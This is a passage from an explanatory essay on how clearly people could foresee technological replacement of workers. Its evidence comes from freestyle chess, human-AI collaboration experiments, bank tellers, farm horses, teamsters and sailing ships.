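But this is one tournament, described by the man who launched the format. The winning team also had three computers, so some of its success may have come from comparing their suggestions, which needs little chess skill. A fair test would have entered the same three computers with a simple rule for choosing between their moves.

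There is even less evidence about when people stopped adding anything. Kasparov's essay describes no freestyle event after 2005. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes Kasparov's later verdict on people playing against machines: "a few years of struggle for supremacy. Then, game over." That verdict doesn't cover people working with machines, and the same book still presented the freestyle result as a success for them.

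Ratings are evidence that human help became less valuable, but not proof. The top program on the Swedish list at the end of 2020 was rated 722 points above Kasparov's peak, so he could have expected to score about 1.5 points in 100 games against it. A player that much weaker would seldom find a better move than the program's. But a human partner only has to find one occasionally and otherwise accept the program's moves, and a rating for solo play doesn't measure that skill.

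Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use computers, but the results don't show whether human partners still improve a program's play. Every player can use a program, and no programs compete without a human for comparison. Most top-level games are also drawn, which could mean that people add nothing or that the programs already play well enough to hold a draw against anyone. Telling these apart would take a long match between two copies of a program on identical hardware, one with a human partner and one without. Until someone plays such a match, the common claim that human partners are now useless is a plausible guess, and nobody can date the change.

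Outside these contests, the same chess programs that helped young players also replaced part of a trainer's work. Kasparov notes that children with a computer no longer needed a professional trainer to get strong opposition at an early age. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and players had broken it twenty more times by 2010.

### What did experiments find when people worked with AI?

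Laboratory experiments can include the comparison that chess lacks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that reported results for people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They preregistered their plan, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74. These papers described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes.

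The researchers measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

Whether the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone depended mainly on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. In the cases where the AI was better, it still improved people's own results by 0.74, more than the overall average. The AI therefore helped people more than usual on the tasks where it would have done better without them. Someone who compared only their own work with and without the AI could not have known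 that it did better alone.

One set of experiments shows that the break-even point depends on more than the machine's accuracy. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people working with the AI scored 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people working with the AI scored 90 per cent.

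In the checking model, people must have changed at least 5 per cent of the AI's correct answers about reviews to wrong ones, and corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The type of task mattered as well. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

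These experiments provide little evidence about specialisation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also excludes tasks that people or AI can't do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable. Comparing the pair with whichever side scored higher also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is sometimes due to luck.

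The results may also not describe collaboration with current AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same research group, still finds a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone, with an overall effect of 0.53. In the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. This estimated loss is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss may be no larger.

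The small number of tests of AI working alone matters more for recognizing replacement. Over 90 per cent of these effect sizes were reported without a result for the AI alone, so they can show that AI helps people, but not whether a person using the AI still does better than the AI by itself.

### What happened to bank tellers after the cash machine?

Bank tellers are the best-known example used to argue that a machine can help the workers it seems to threaten. The first US cash machine opened in 1969. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), there were about 100,000 by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. The machines took over the tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits, but the number of tellers didn't fall as the machines spread.

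Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent more of their time selling financial products and helping customers whose needs a machine couldn't meet.

These figures imply a small fall in teller employment, not a rise. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, banks needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. A 43 per cent increase implies 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches. If no new branches had opened, the fall would have been 35 per cent.

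Cash machines may not be the only reason banks opened new branches. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), notes that deregulation also encouraged banks to open them. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, likewise attributes the long expansion to deregulation and the mergers that followed. If most of the branches would have opened anyway, cash machines were replacing tellers all along, and the growth of banking hid the replacement.

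Managers' decisions also affected tellers. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that the banks reorganised lower-skilled jobs differently, with different effects on their tellers.

Teller employment did eventually fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and 607,960 in the May 2007 edition. The number then fell to 544,150 in the May 2011 edition, 423,570 in the May 2020 survey and 340,820 in the May 2023 survey, a drop of 44 per cent in sixteen years. The bureau's latest figure, which comes from its employment projections and not from the same survey, is 339,200 in 2025. The bureau expects a further 13 per cent fall by 2035.

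Oks blames the iPhone, arguing that cash machines took over tasks inside the branch while mobile banking removed the need to visit one. The timing of branch closures is consistent with this argument. Narayanan and colleagues find that the number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Banks were most likely to close branches where customers moved their money for better interest rates, and those customers also tend to be comfortable with digital banking. The pandemic sped up the closures, with more than 4,000 in 2020.

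But closures account for only part of the decline. Between 2011 and 2023 the number of tellers fell by 37 per cent and the number of branches by about 22 per cent, so the number of tellers per branch fell by about a fifth. Mobile banking could explain some of that, since fewer customers came in, but the bureau also expects more capable cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the need for tellers.

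The start of the decline is also disputed. Oks says that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, which would rule out the financial crisis as a cause. But his figures cover only full-time tellers, and the bureau's count of all tellers fell by a tenth between May 2007 and May 2011, when mobile banking was still new.

If Oks is mostly right, cash machines assisted tellers and a different technology replaced them. So a teller in 2005 could have studied cash machines carefully and learnt little about whether the job was safe.

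Forecasters predicted the decline in bank teller jobs too early, then underestimated its speed. A 1997 article from the New York Fed predicted that telephone banking and scaled-down supermarket branches would reduce retail banking staff, but the number of tellers was still growing between 2002 and 2007. In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that teller jobs would fall by about 8 per cent by 2026. According to Bankrate (2019), they fell by slightly more than that within a year. The bureau later forecast a 12 per cent fall between 2018 and 2028, but its surveys show a 20 per cent fall between 2020 and 2023 alone.

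Meanwhile, commentators kept telling the reassuring version. Bessen's 2015 article gave figures for branches only up to 2004. *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019), an op-ed republished by Brookings, still presented tellers as workers whose jobs had survived automation. Oks quotes US Vice President J. D. Vance as saying that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. According to Oks, that hasn't been true for years.

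Fortune (2026) gives a more careful account, describing teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010 and the cash machine as a limited threat to someone in mid-career in the 1980s, who could have retired before the decline began. Someone who became a teller in 2007 because of that stability would have seen almost half the jobs disappear by 2023.

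## Who saw the end of the working horse coming, and when?

Railways took long-distance haulage away from horses in the nineteenth century, yet England ended the century with more horses than before. In 1831 the owner of a coach service forecast the "annihilation" of his trade, and he was right about coaches. The LessWrong essay *learning more from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations. The essay, citing the historian F. M. L. Thompson, reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

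In England the number of horses per person fell as people moved to towns. In the more rural United States it was still rising in 1900. Steam engines had by then been increasing the demand for horses for seventy years, so an American breeder had some reason to expect the same from petrol engines. But petrol engines, unlike steam engines, could also make the short trips, and eventually pull a cultivator between rows of corn.

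### How fast did horses disappear?

Official counts show a much smaller fall between 1930 and 1950 than the 90 per cent that Jones claims. Csorba's (1959) report for the US Department of Agriculture, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives 19.1 million animals on farms in 1930 and 7.8 million in 1950, a fall of 59 per cent. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the animals' pulling power at 16.5 million horsepower in 1930 and 7.7 million in 1950, a fall of 53 per cent. The two percentages probably differ because a count of animals includes colts too young to work.

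Jones may have meant horses per person. The US population grew from about 123 million to 151 million over those twenty years, so the number of farm horses and mules per person fell by about 67 per cent, still well short of 90 per cent. He also says that 93 per cent of the 25 million horses of 1920 had disappeared "not very long after". Farms still had almost 3 million horses and mules in 1960, so a 93 per cent fall took more than forty years.

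| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | almost 3 million | 97% | 72% (1959) |

The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The decline after 1920 was roughly linear. Farms lost about 670,000 animals a year in the 1920s, 460,000 in the 1930s, 670,000 in the 1940s and 550,000 between 1950 and 1958. In percentage terms the decline sped up, from 3 per cent a year in the 1920s to 10 per cent a year in the 1950s, because the herd was shrinking while yearly losses stayed similar.

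"Sudden" better describes the decline in towns and mines. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then by more than four-fifths to 380,000 in 1925.

The last two columns of the table show that in 1940 tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of farm pulling power, but more than three-quarters of farms had no tractor. Large farms had bought them first. A farmer who judged the change by the neighbours would also have reached different conclusions in different regions. By 1940, 45 per cent of farms had a tractor in the states from the Dakotas to Missouri, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in Alabama, Mississippi, Kentucky and Tennessee.

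Ownership figures also understate how many farms used tractors. Many owners ploughed their neighbours' land for a fee, and in studies from 1915 to 1922 at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work of this kind.

### Why did farmers with tractors keep their horses?

In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept horses or mules, and in 1954 about a third still did. Many farmers' fondness for their animals played some part, but Olmstead and Rhode think the main reason was that early tractors could do only a few jobs.

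The first petrol tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive machinery by a belt, but they couldn't weed growing crops or power towed equipment. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could work among rows of growing plants, and one of the first with a shaft to drive towed machinery. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for anything.

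Tractors matched horses one job at a time over about thirty years, so for most of that period a farmer who said the farm couldn't do without horses was right.

These improvements also help explain why so many horses lost their work in twenty years even though engines, at Jones's steady rate, got only modestly better. Engine power was a small part of what changed. In a statistical model of state data from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode find that cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, account for about 22 per cent of the spread of tractors, and larger farms for about 8 per cent. The model captures most of the spread only as differences between years. Olmstead and Rhode attribute much of this to better design, but those differences also include the spread of information, so the model can't separate the effect of better machines from the effect of farmers learning about them.

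Prices were the other reason horses lasted. Unlike the clerks in the letter-sorting example, horses got cheaper to buy and feed as tractors spread. Farmers who bought tractors needed fewer horses, and by 1925 the price of a grown horse, after inflation, was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed got cheaper too. With fewer horses and mules to feed, the cropland used to feed them fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 65 million by 1930, which left more land to grow crops for sale and pushed crop prices down.

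The effect was strongest where there were hardly any tractors. In the four states around Alabama, only 1.3 per cent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of their animals. According to company records, Caterpillar's dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part-exchange to the South to keep them off the local market. A southern farmer who compared costs that year would have found that horses had become a better bargain.

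Earlier historians had also compared the costs and found little difference between horses and tractors over several decades. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this shows only that the market for horses worked, with the price of a horse falling to whatever level kept it worth buying. The gap in cost can therefore stay narrow and stable while the old technology is being replaced, which makes the replacement harder to recognise.

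Falling prices couldn't protect horses indefinitely, because a horse costs money to keep even if it is free to buy. The LessWrong essay gives an example with invented numbers. In a day, a horse can plough one acre, and a tractor can either plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles of goods. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. Keeping the horse is worthwhile only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than its daily keep.

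Cheap hay made horses cheaper to keep, but they also needed daily care. The USDA estimated that, compared with about 1919, tractors in 1944 saved 940 million hours of field labour and 760 million hours of animal care.

### What did horse breeders know?

Rearing a horse for work took about three years, so breeders had to decide each season whether anyone would want one three years later. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one. Economists call the general version of this ratio, an asset's market price divided by the cost of replacing it, "Tobin's q", after James Tobin. For horses they suggest "Dobbin's q":

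q = price of a grown horse / cost of rearing one

If a colt costs $100 to rear and a grown horse sells for $80, q (the sale price divided by the rearing cost) is 0.8, and buying a grown horse is cheaper than rearing one. Rearing horses for sale is profitable when q is above 1.

To estimate the ratio q over time, they took a 1912 USDA survey of the cost of raising a horse to the age of three and adjusted it for later prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit. They then compared q with the number of colts under a year old as a share of all horses and mules. Both fell sharply in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and fell again after the late 1930s. A lasting 10 per cent drop in q reduced the share of colts by roughly 7 to 9 per cent over three years.

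Breeders had begun to leave the business before the number of farm horses and mules peaked. In six states with good records, among them Iowa, Illinois and Kansas, the number of stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) registered for breeding peaked around 1915, three years before that. By the mid-1920s it had typically fallen by more than two-thirds in ten years. Registration cost very little in most states, so the fall probably means many owners had stopped offering their animals for breeding.

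By then, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers were acquiring each year. That range somewhat understates the horses' share, because it counts the power a tractor delivers through a belt, which is greater than its pulling power. Even by a stricter measure, purchases had shifted to tractors long before the stock of power on farms did. Horses and mules still made up 60 per cent of that stock in 1930.

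Simple arithmetic shows why changes in breeding were hard to see in the total number of horses. In 1931 the USDA said that farms needed 1.3 million new colts a year to maintain the number of horses and mules. With about 19 million animals on farms, that implies an average life of roughly 15 years. Suppose a county has 1,500 horses spread evenly across those ages, so that 100 die each year and breeders normally replace them.

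| Years after the change | Horses left if breeders supply 50 a year | Horses left if breeders supply none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,450 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 15 | 750 | 0 |

If the number of new horses each year halves, the total falls by only 3.3 per cent in the first year. Somebody counting the horses in the fields would see a slight dip, easily put down to a bad year, even though a count of foals would show a collapse. If breeding stopped, two-thirds of the horses would still be there five years later.

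The actual figures look much like the middle column. In 1931 the USDA reported that breeders were producing only half the colts needed. Over the 1920s the number of farm horses and mules fell each year by an average of 2.6 per cent of its 1920 level. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Few farmers sped up the decline. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

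Jones's 90 per cent fall would have left only 1.9 million horses in 1950. If horses live 15 years, nearly all of them would have been born after 1935, so breeders would have had to supply fewer than 130,000 a year, a tenth of the normal number.

Even the number of horses and mules still on farms overstated how much work they did. Csorba reports a 1956 survey in which about a third of farms used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days in the year. About 15 per cent of the animals did no farm work.

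There is strong evidence that breeders adjusted early, but it is less clear that they foresaw the end of the working horse. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that breeders "saw the handwriting on the wall", but a breeder who only watched prices would also have adjusted early. Breeders had also cut back sharply when horse prices fell in the mid-1890s, before tractors were a threat. Around 1915 they were already losing customers, since the number of horses and mules off farms fell by more than a third between 1910 and 1920.

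Horse breeding partly recovered in the 1930s. During the Depression, farmers bought fewer tractors, tractor prices rose relative to other prices, and breeders registered more stallions again. This also suggests that breeders did not think the horse was finished, although they needed to believe only that somebody would pay for a horse three years later.

The price of a grown horse is better evidence of long-term beliefs, because the horse had a dozen years of work ahead of it. That price halved, but crop prices also fell, so buyers may have expected horses to be useful for a shorter time, or they may just have expected to earn less from farming.

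### Who still expected horses to stay?

Some of the most confident statements that horses would remain came from people selling tractors. In a 1915 sales booklet, International Harvester said that farmers would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. That year the magazine *Prairie Farmer* told its readers, "Do not do away with the horse", and described the tractor as a way to take the heavy burdens off the horse's shoulders. In 1924 International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which could do much of the light work too.

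The company may not have believed what its booklet said, since a salesman talking to a farmer who owned six horses had an obvious motive to present the tractor as an addition to them. But that description was also accurate for the machines on sale in 1915.

Town newspapers took a similar view of trucks. In 1915 the *Boston Evening Transcript* was still considering a "mixed system of horses and motors". This was a good forecast for farms over the next 25 years, as the farms that had both in 1940 show, but the newspaper was wrong to treat the mixture as a settled arrangement.

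USDA officials had better data than anyone and seem to have read it differently from the breeders. They published articles with titles such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight" in the mid-1920s, and returned to the subject in the 1931 yearbook. Calling the fall in colt numbers a shortage assumes that farmers would want about as many horses as before, yet by 1931 tractors already supplied 40 per cent of farm pulling power. An official might reasonably have worried that horses would run out before tractors, which did not yet have rubber tyres, could do every job. But if the headlines reflect what the department expected, this is the clearest case of recognition lag in the history of the horse, because the officials saw the same decline in breeding as the breeders did.

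The Horse Association of America, which campaigned against the tractor, can hardly have overlooked the threat to the horse. It argued that farmers who bought tractors lost their self-sufficiency because they had to pay for fuel and machinery instead of growing feed for horses, and that this caused many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode reply that tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of farm spending, but their figure is for 1955, so it doesn't settle what happened to indebted farmers thirty years earlier. They also say that the land freed from growing feed almost certainly depressed crop prices and contributed to the farm troubles between the wars, so the association may have been right that tractors hurt farmers, though for a different reason than the one it gave.

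Public statements like the association's are poor evidence of private belief, because a trade body defends its trade whatever its members expect. The financial decisions of lenders and manufacturers are better evidence. Supporters of the horse complained that local banks accepted tractors as security for loans but refused horses. The number of firms making tractors rose from 6 in 1905 to 61 in 1915 and 186 in 1921, although about two-thirds of them left the industry over the next three years.

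Except for Ford, the companies that succeeded in the tractor business were established makers of farm equipment. Eight firms with a full range of farm implements had 26 per cent of wheeled-tractor sales in 1921 and 96 per cent in 1929. These companies had built their businesses on horse-drawn machines, and they moved to tractors while horses still supplied most of the power.

### Did teamsters see the truck coming?

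Breeders could respond to the price of a horse, but a young man choosing a trade in 1912 had to guess what it would pay for the next forty years. In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) ask whether American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn goods wagons, behaved as if they expected motor trucks to replace them.

Their model divides a working life into two halves. Young people choose an occupation and, in the simplest version, can't leave it. At first nobody expects demand for the occupation to fall. In the next stage, which the researchers call *anticipatory dread*, demand is still high but everyone knows that it could collapse in any period. In the last stage, demand has collapsed.

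An invented example shows what dread does to wages. Suppose other jobs pay $100 in each half of a working life, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a teamster's pay will drop to $50 in the second half. To be as attractive as the $200 available elsewhere, teaming has to pay $112.50 for as long as demand lasts:

112.50 + (0.6 × 112.50) + (0.4 × 50) = 200

The researchers call the extra $12.50 an *obsolescence rent*. Employers end up paying it because young people stay out of the trade until they do. When the collapse comes, too many people are stuck in the trade, so pay falls below the lower level where it eventually settles.

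In a second version of the model, some workers can change jobs halfway through their lives. An older man who can move needs only $100 to take up teaming, so $112.50 attracts him. The model therefore predicts that before demand falls, a doomed occupation will have fewer workers, higher wages and an older workforce. If demand had already fallen, wages would go down with employment. Any trade that stops recruiting gets older, as happened later with telephone operators, so the more distinctive prediction is that older people will start joining.

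The researchers place the dread between about 1910 and 1919. The United States had only about 10,000 registered trucks in 1910, compared with 460,000 cars, but it had 250,000 trucks by 1916 and just over a million by 1920. The researchers also searched *Scientific American* for articles on motor trucks. They found 11 from 1901 to 1910, only six of which were about what would now count as trucks, and 96 from 1911 to 1920.

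Those articles treated the truck's victory over the horse as uncertain. A 1913 cost comparison found that horses pulling half a ton or two tons went further on a dollar than a petrol truck of the same size, though not as far as an electric one. In 1918 the magazine judged that the First World War had led people to adopt trucks perhaps twenty years sooner than they otherwise would have. The war showed that trucks worked, and afterwards the army sold many of its own to civilians.

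Researchers using census records counted 421,983 teamsters in 1910, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. Employment fell by 17 per cent in the 1910s, when people feared for the trade, and by 49 per cent in the 1920s.

The first of these falls is weaker evidence than it looks. The census's own published figures, which define the occupation differently, show a fall of only 5 per cent between 1910 and 1920. Teamsters' share of working men was also already shrinking before trucks mattered. By the researchers' count, it fell 21 per cent between 1900 and 1910 and 23 per cent between 1910 and 1920. If dread began in about 1910, it barely changed the trend.

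The age pattern is more persuasive. The researchers linked individual men from one census to the next and compared 1910–1920 with the decade before. Among men who were 20 at the start of each decade, those in other work were only about two-thirds as likely to have become teamsters ten years later in the second decade as in the first, and those who were already teamsters were about 80 per cent as likely to have stayed. Among the oldest men, both rates rose.

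A wartime shortage of young workers could produce much the same result. If factories and the army took the young men, employers would have had to pay more and hire older drivers, whether or not anyone was afraid of trucks. But a shortage should also have affected general labourers, the group that exchanged the most workers with teaming apart from farming. Among labourers, the chance of joining rose only slightly with age over the same decade. This comparison is the best reason to think the cause was specific to teamsters, although young men may have just preferred driving motors to driving horses.

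The wage evidence is less convincing. Cavounidis and colleagues use union pay scales in five cities to compare teamsters with carpenters, hod carriers and other trades that had paid similar wages in the 1890s. By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was 8.1 per cent higher than in 1913–1916, but the rise is only marginally significant. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8 per cent in a year.

The researchers acknowledge that the war may have raised demand for hauling, but note that railway tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. Teamsters, however, mostly moved goods within cities, which railway tonnage measures only indirectly. The pay series also starts in 1913, three years after the dread supposedly began, so it offers no comparison with pay before then. Relative pay didn't begin to rise until 1917, the year America entered the war.

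If the age pattern does reflect fear of trucks, young men were acting on that fear while newspapers were still discussing a mixed system. The two may be consistent, because the newspaper was describing what it thought most likely, while a man with forty years of work ahead could sensibly avoid a trade that had a 40 per cent chance of collapsing. He could also see motors replacing horses in related trades. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of carriage and hack drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000 and stable hands from 63,000 to 19,000, while chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000.

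Age also affected which jobs teamsters moved into. Of those who left for other work in the 1920s, 13 per cent of the youngest group became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. Another 19 per cent of the oldest became farmers, an occupation the tractor would soon shrink too. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had removed the need for 1.7 million farm workers.

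### Are workers avoiding threatened occupations today?

Cavounidis and colleagues look for the same signs in recent American data. They measure threat using Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. They could follow 301 of these occupations from 2005 to 2019.

They found that in an occupation with a 100 per cent risk, employment grew about 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly than in one with no risk, weekly earnings grew about 0.4 points a year faster, and the average age of workers rose by roughly 0.9 years more over the whole period. To leave out jobs that computers might already have been taking, they repeated the analysis for occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013. The gaps in employment and earnings shrank but didn't disappear.

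Slower growth in employment combined with faster growth in pay suggests that workers were avoiding these jobs, since falling demand would have held pay down. But the pay result is fragile. When the researchers controlled for workers' age, education and other characteristics, the effect over the whole period fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect after 2013 hardly changed. Low-paid workers also did well in those later years, and many of them do jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk. A tight labour market and higher minimum wages could have raised their pay even if nobody was worried about computers.

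Truck drivers, the teamsters' successors, now face the prospect of self-driving trucks. The researchers compared men's moves into and out of trucking in 2005–2006 and 2015–2018 with moves in similar but less threatened occupations. Relative to those occupations, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to enter trucking, while most older groups became more likely to enter it. Drivers in their late forties and early fifties were also more likely to stay.

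The youngest men don't fit the model, which predicts that they would be the most reluctant to enter trucking. Among men of 30 and under, entry into trucking changed about as much as entry into the comparison occupations. The researchers decided not to present the evidence on truckers' total employment and wages because it varies so much between data sources. They add that self-driving trucks have seemed "five years away" for a decade, and that people who still become truckers probably doubt that they will arrive soon.

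In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, reported a historic shortage of drivers, rising pay and a high average driver age. An employer would see this as a recruitment problem, but the model also predicts this pattern for an occupation that young people expect to disappear. Similarly, the shortage of colts that the USDA reported was partly a sign that breeders no longer expected to sell them.

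## What warning did sailing-ship owners, human computers and telephone operators have?

Steamships replaced sailing ships in ocean freight one route at a time. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) reproduces a timetable by the economic historian C. Knick Harley. Steam became competitive with sail in about 1855 on 500-mile routes to northern Europe, and in about 1865 on routes of up to 3,000 miles in the Mediterranean fruit and cotton trades. It became competitive on the 5,000-mile New Orleans cotton route in about 1875, and on the 13,500-mile route from San Francisco only in about 1895. A shipowner in the San Francisco grain trade could therefore have watched steam take over longer and longer routes for forty years before it threatened his own. Telephone operators and human computers had much less warning.

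Distance mattered because a steamer had to carry its own coal. *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, explains that the coal took up room that could have held paying cargo. For example, a hypothetical steamer might carry 3,000 tons of coal and cargo combined and burn 20 tons of coal every 100 miles. A better engine would cut the coal burned over that distance to 10 tons.

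| Length of voyage | Cargo with the old engine | Cargo with the better engine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 miles | 2,900 tons | 2,950 tons |
| 3,000 miles | 2,400 tons | 2,700 tons |
| 6,000 miles | 1,800 tons | 2,400 tons |
| 13,500 miles | 300 tons | 1,650 tons |

If the steamer is fast enough to compete with sailing ships when it carries at least 2,400 tons of cargo, it can compete up to 3,000 miles with the old engine and up to 6,000 with the better one. Halving coal use therefore doubles the distance. On the San Francisco route, the steamer carries more than five times as much cargo with the better engine as with the old one, but still too little to compete with sailing ships.

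Engines alone can't explain Harley's timetable, though. Geels cites an estimate that compound engines, which use the same steam twice, could cut coal consumption by 60 per cent. By this rule, that saving would multiply the distance by two and a half, but the actual limit rose 27-fold. Steamers also gained from coaling stations, cheaper iron hulls and faster unloading in port.

### How did steam help sailing ships?

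Before steamers could carry cargo across an ocean, they helped the sailing ships that did. British engineers experimented with steam tugs from the late 1780s, and tugs later pulled large sailing ships in and out of port against the wind and tide. From 1838 the British government paid steamship companies to carry mail across the oceans. A merchant who sent a letter from London to America by sailing ship typically waited four months for the reply. Steamships carried mail faster, which helped him send his sailing ships where there was cargo.

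Some ships had both sails and an engine. According to the book *Steam-Ships*, people at sea long regarded steam "merely as auxiliary to sails, to be used in calms", much as people on land first saw railways as feeders for canals. This was a fair description of the engines of the time, since a wooden ship couldn't hold enough coal for a long voyage.

Steamers also created work for sailing ships, because sail was the cheapest way to deliver coal to the distant stations where steamers refuelled. *The collier problem* quotes a claim that the shipping line P&O needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamers. Historians have studied this traffic very little, so the ratio may be rough, but it implies that each new steamer gave work to more than three sailing ships.

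World trade was growing quickly too. By Geels's figures, ships carried 20 million tons of goods in 1840 and 140 million in 1887. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes steam and sail tonnage as increasing side by side for thirty years. Steam's share of British tonnage rose from 4.7 per cent in 1850 to 16.6 per cent in 1869 and 51 per cent in 1883. For much of that time, an owner who counted sailing ships would have seen a healthy trade, and would have found a warning only in steam's rising share of tonnage.

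### What could a shipowner have seen?

Sailing-ship owners could have followed the improvement in steam engines. Raising boiler pressure was the main way to save coal, and typical pressure doubled about every ten years, from 5 pounds per square inch in the 1830s to 10 in the 1840s, 20 in the 1850s and 40 in the early 1860s. Over that period, steamers were still losing to sailing ships on every long freight route. Harley's list of routes would have been as good a warning, like the list of ever stronger players that chess programs could beat.

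Passengers switched from sail to steam much faster than freight did. In 1863, 45 per cent of European emigrants travelled by steamer, and by 1866, 81 per cent did. Passengers cared about speed and regularity, and steamers were much better on both. *From Sail to Steam* (2025), a study of ships arriving at Barcelona, estimates that steam cut travel times by 61 to 70 per cent, and by more in winter. Emigrants had mostly stayed with sail because it was cheap. The steamer *City of Glasgow* made a good profit carrying 400 passengers in 1850, so the owners of emigrant sailing ships had about thirteen years' warning before the rapid switch.

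Until about 1835, many people thought ocean steamers were impossible, although the *Savannah* had crossed the Atlantic in 1819 with an engine to help its sails. Some also believed that iron ships would sink because iron is heavier than water. But steam's enthusiasts made expensive mistakes too. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was six times larger than other ships of its time so that it could carry enough coal to reach Australia and return. It never made money, and an owner who had copied it would have gone bankrupt despite being right about steam.

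Premiums on ships with screw propellers fell from 4 per cent to 1.25 per cent during the 1850s, and Lloyd's lowered its premiums on iron ships in 1863. These reductions show that insurers were growing more confident that such ships were safe, but not that they expected the ships to replace sail.

The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, was a clearer signal. It shortened the voyage to India, but sailing ships could not use it because the winds along it were too weak and changeable. Geels describes a "steamship mania" over the next five years, in which steam's share of British tonnage almost doubled to 31.3 per cent. By 1873 investors had founded more than 20 European steamship companies for the Asian trades.

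Many owners responded by moving their sailing ships to other routes. Sail remained a cheap way to carry bulk cargoes that didn't need to arrive quickly, such as Australian wool, Chilean nitrate and Californian wheat. According to *Shipping, Technological Change*, sailing ships still carried most of Britain's trade with Australia and New Zealand around 1900. An owner who moved to these routes in 1870 could have earned income from them for another twenty or thirty years, so staying with sail doesn't necessarily show that owners failed to foresee its replacement.

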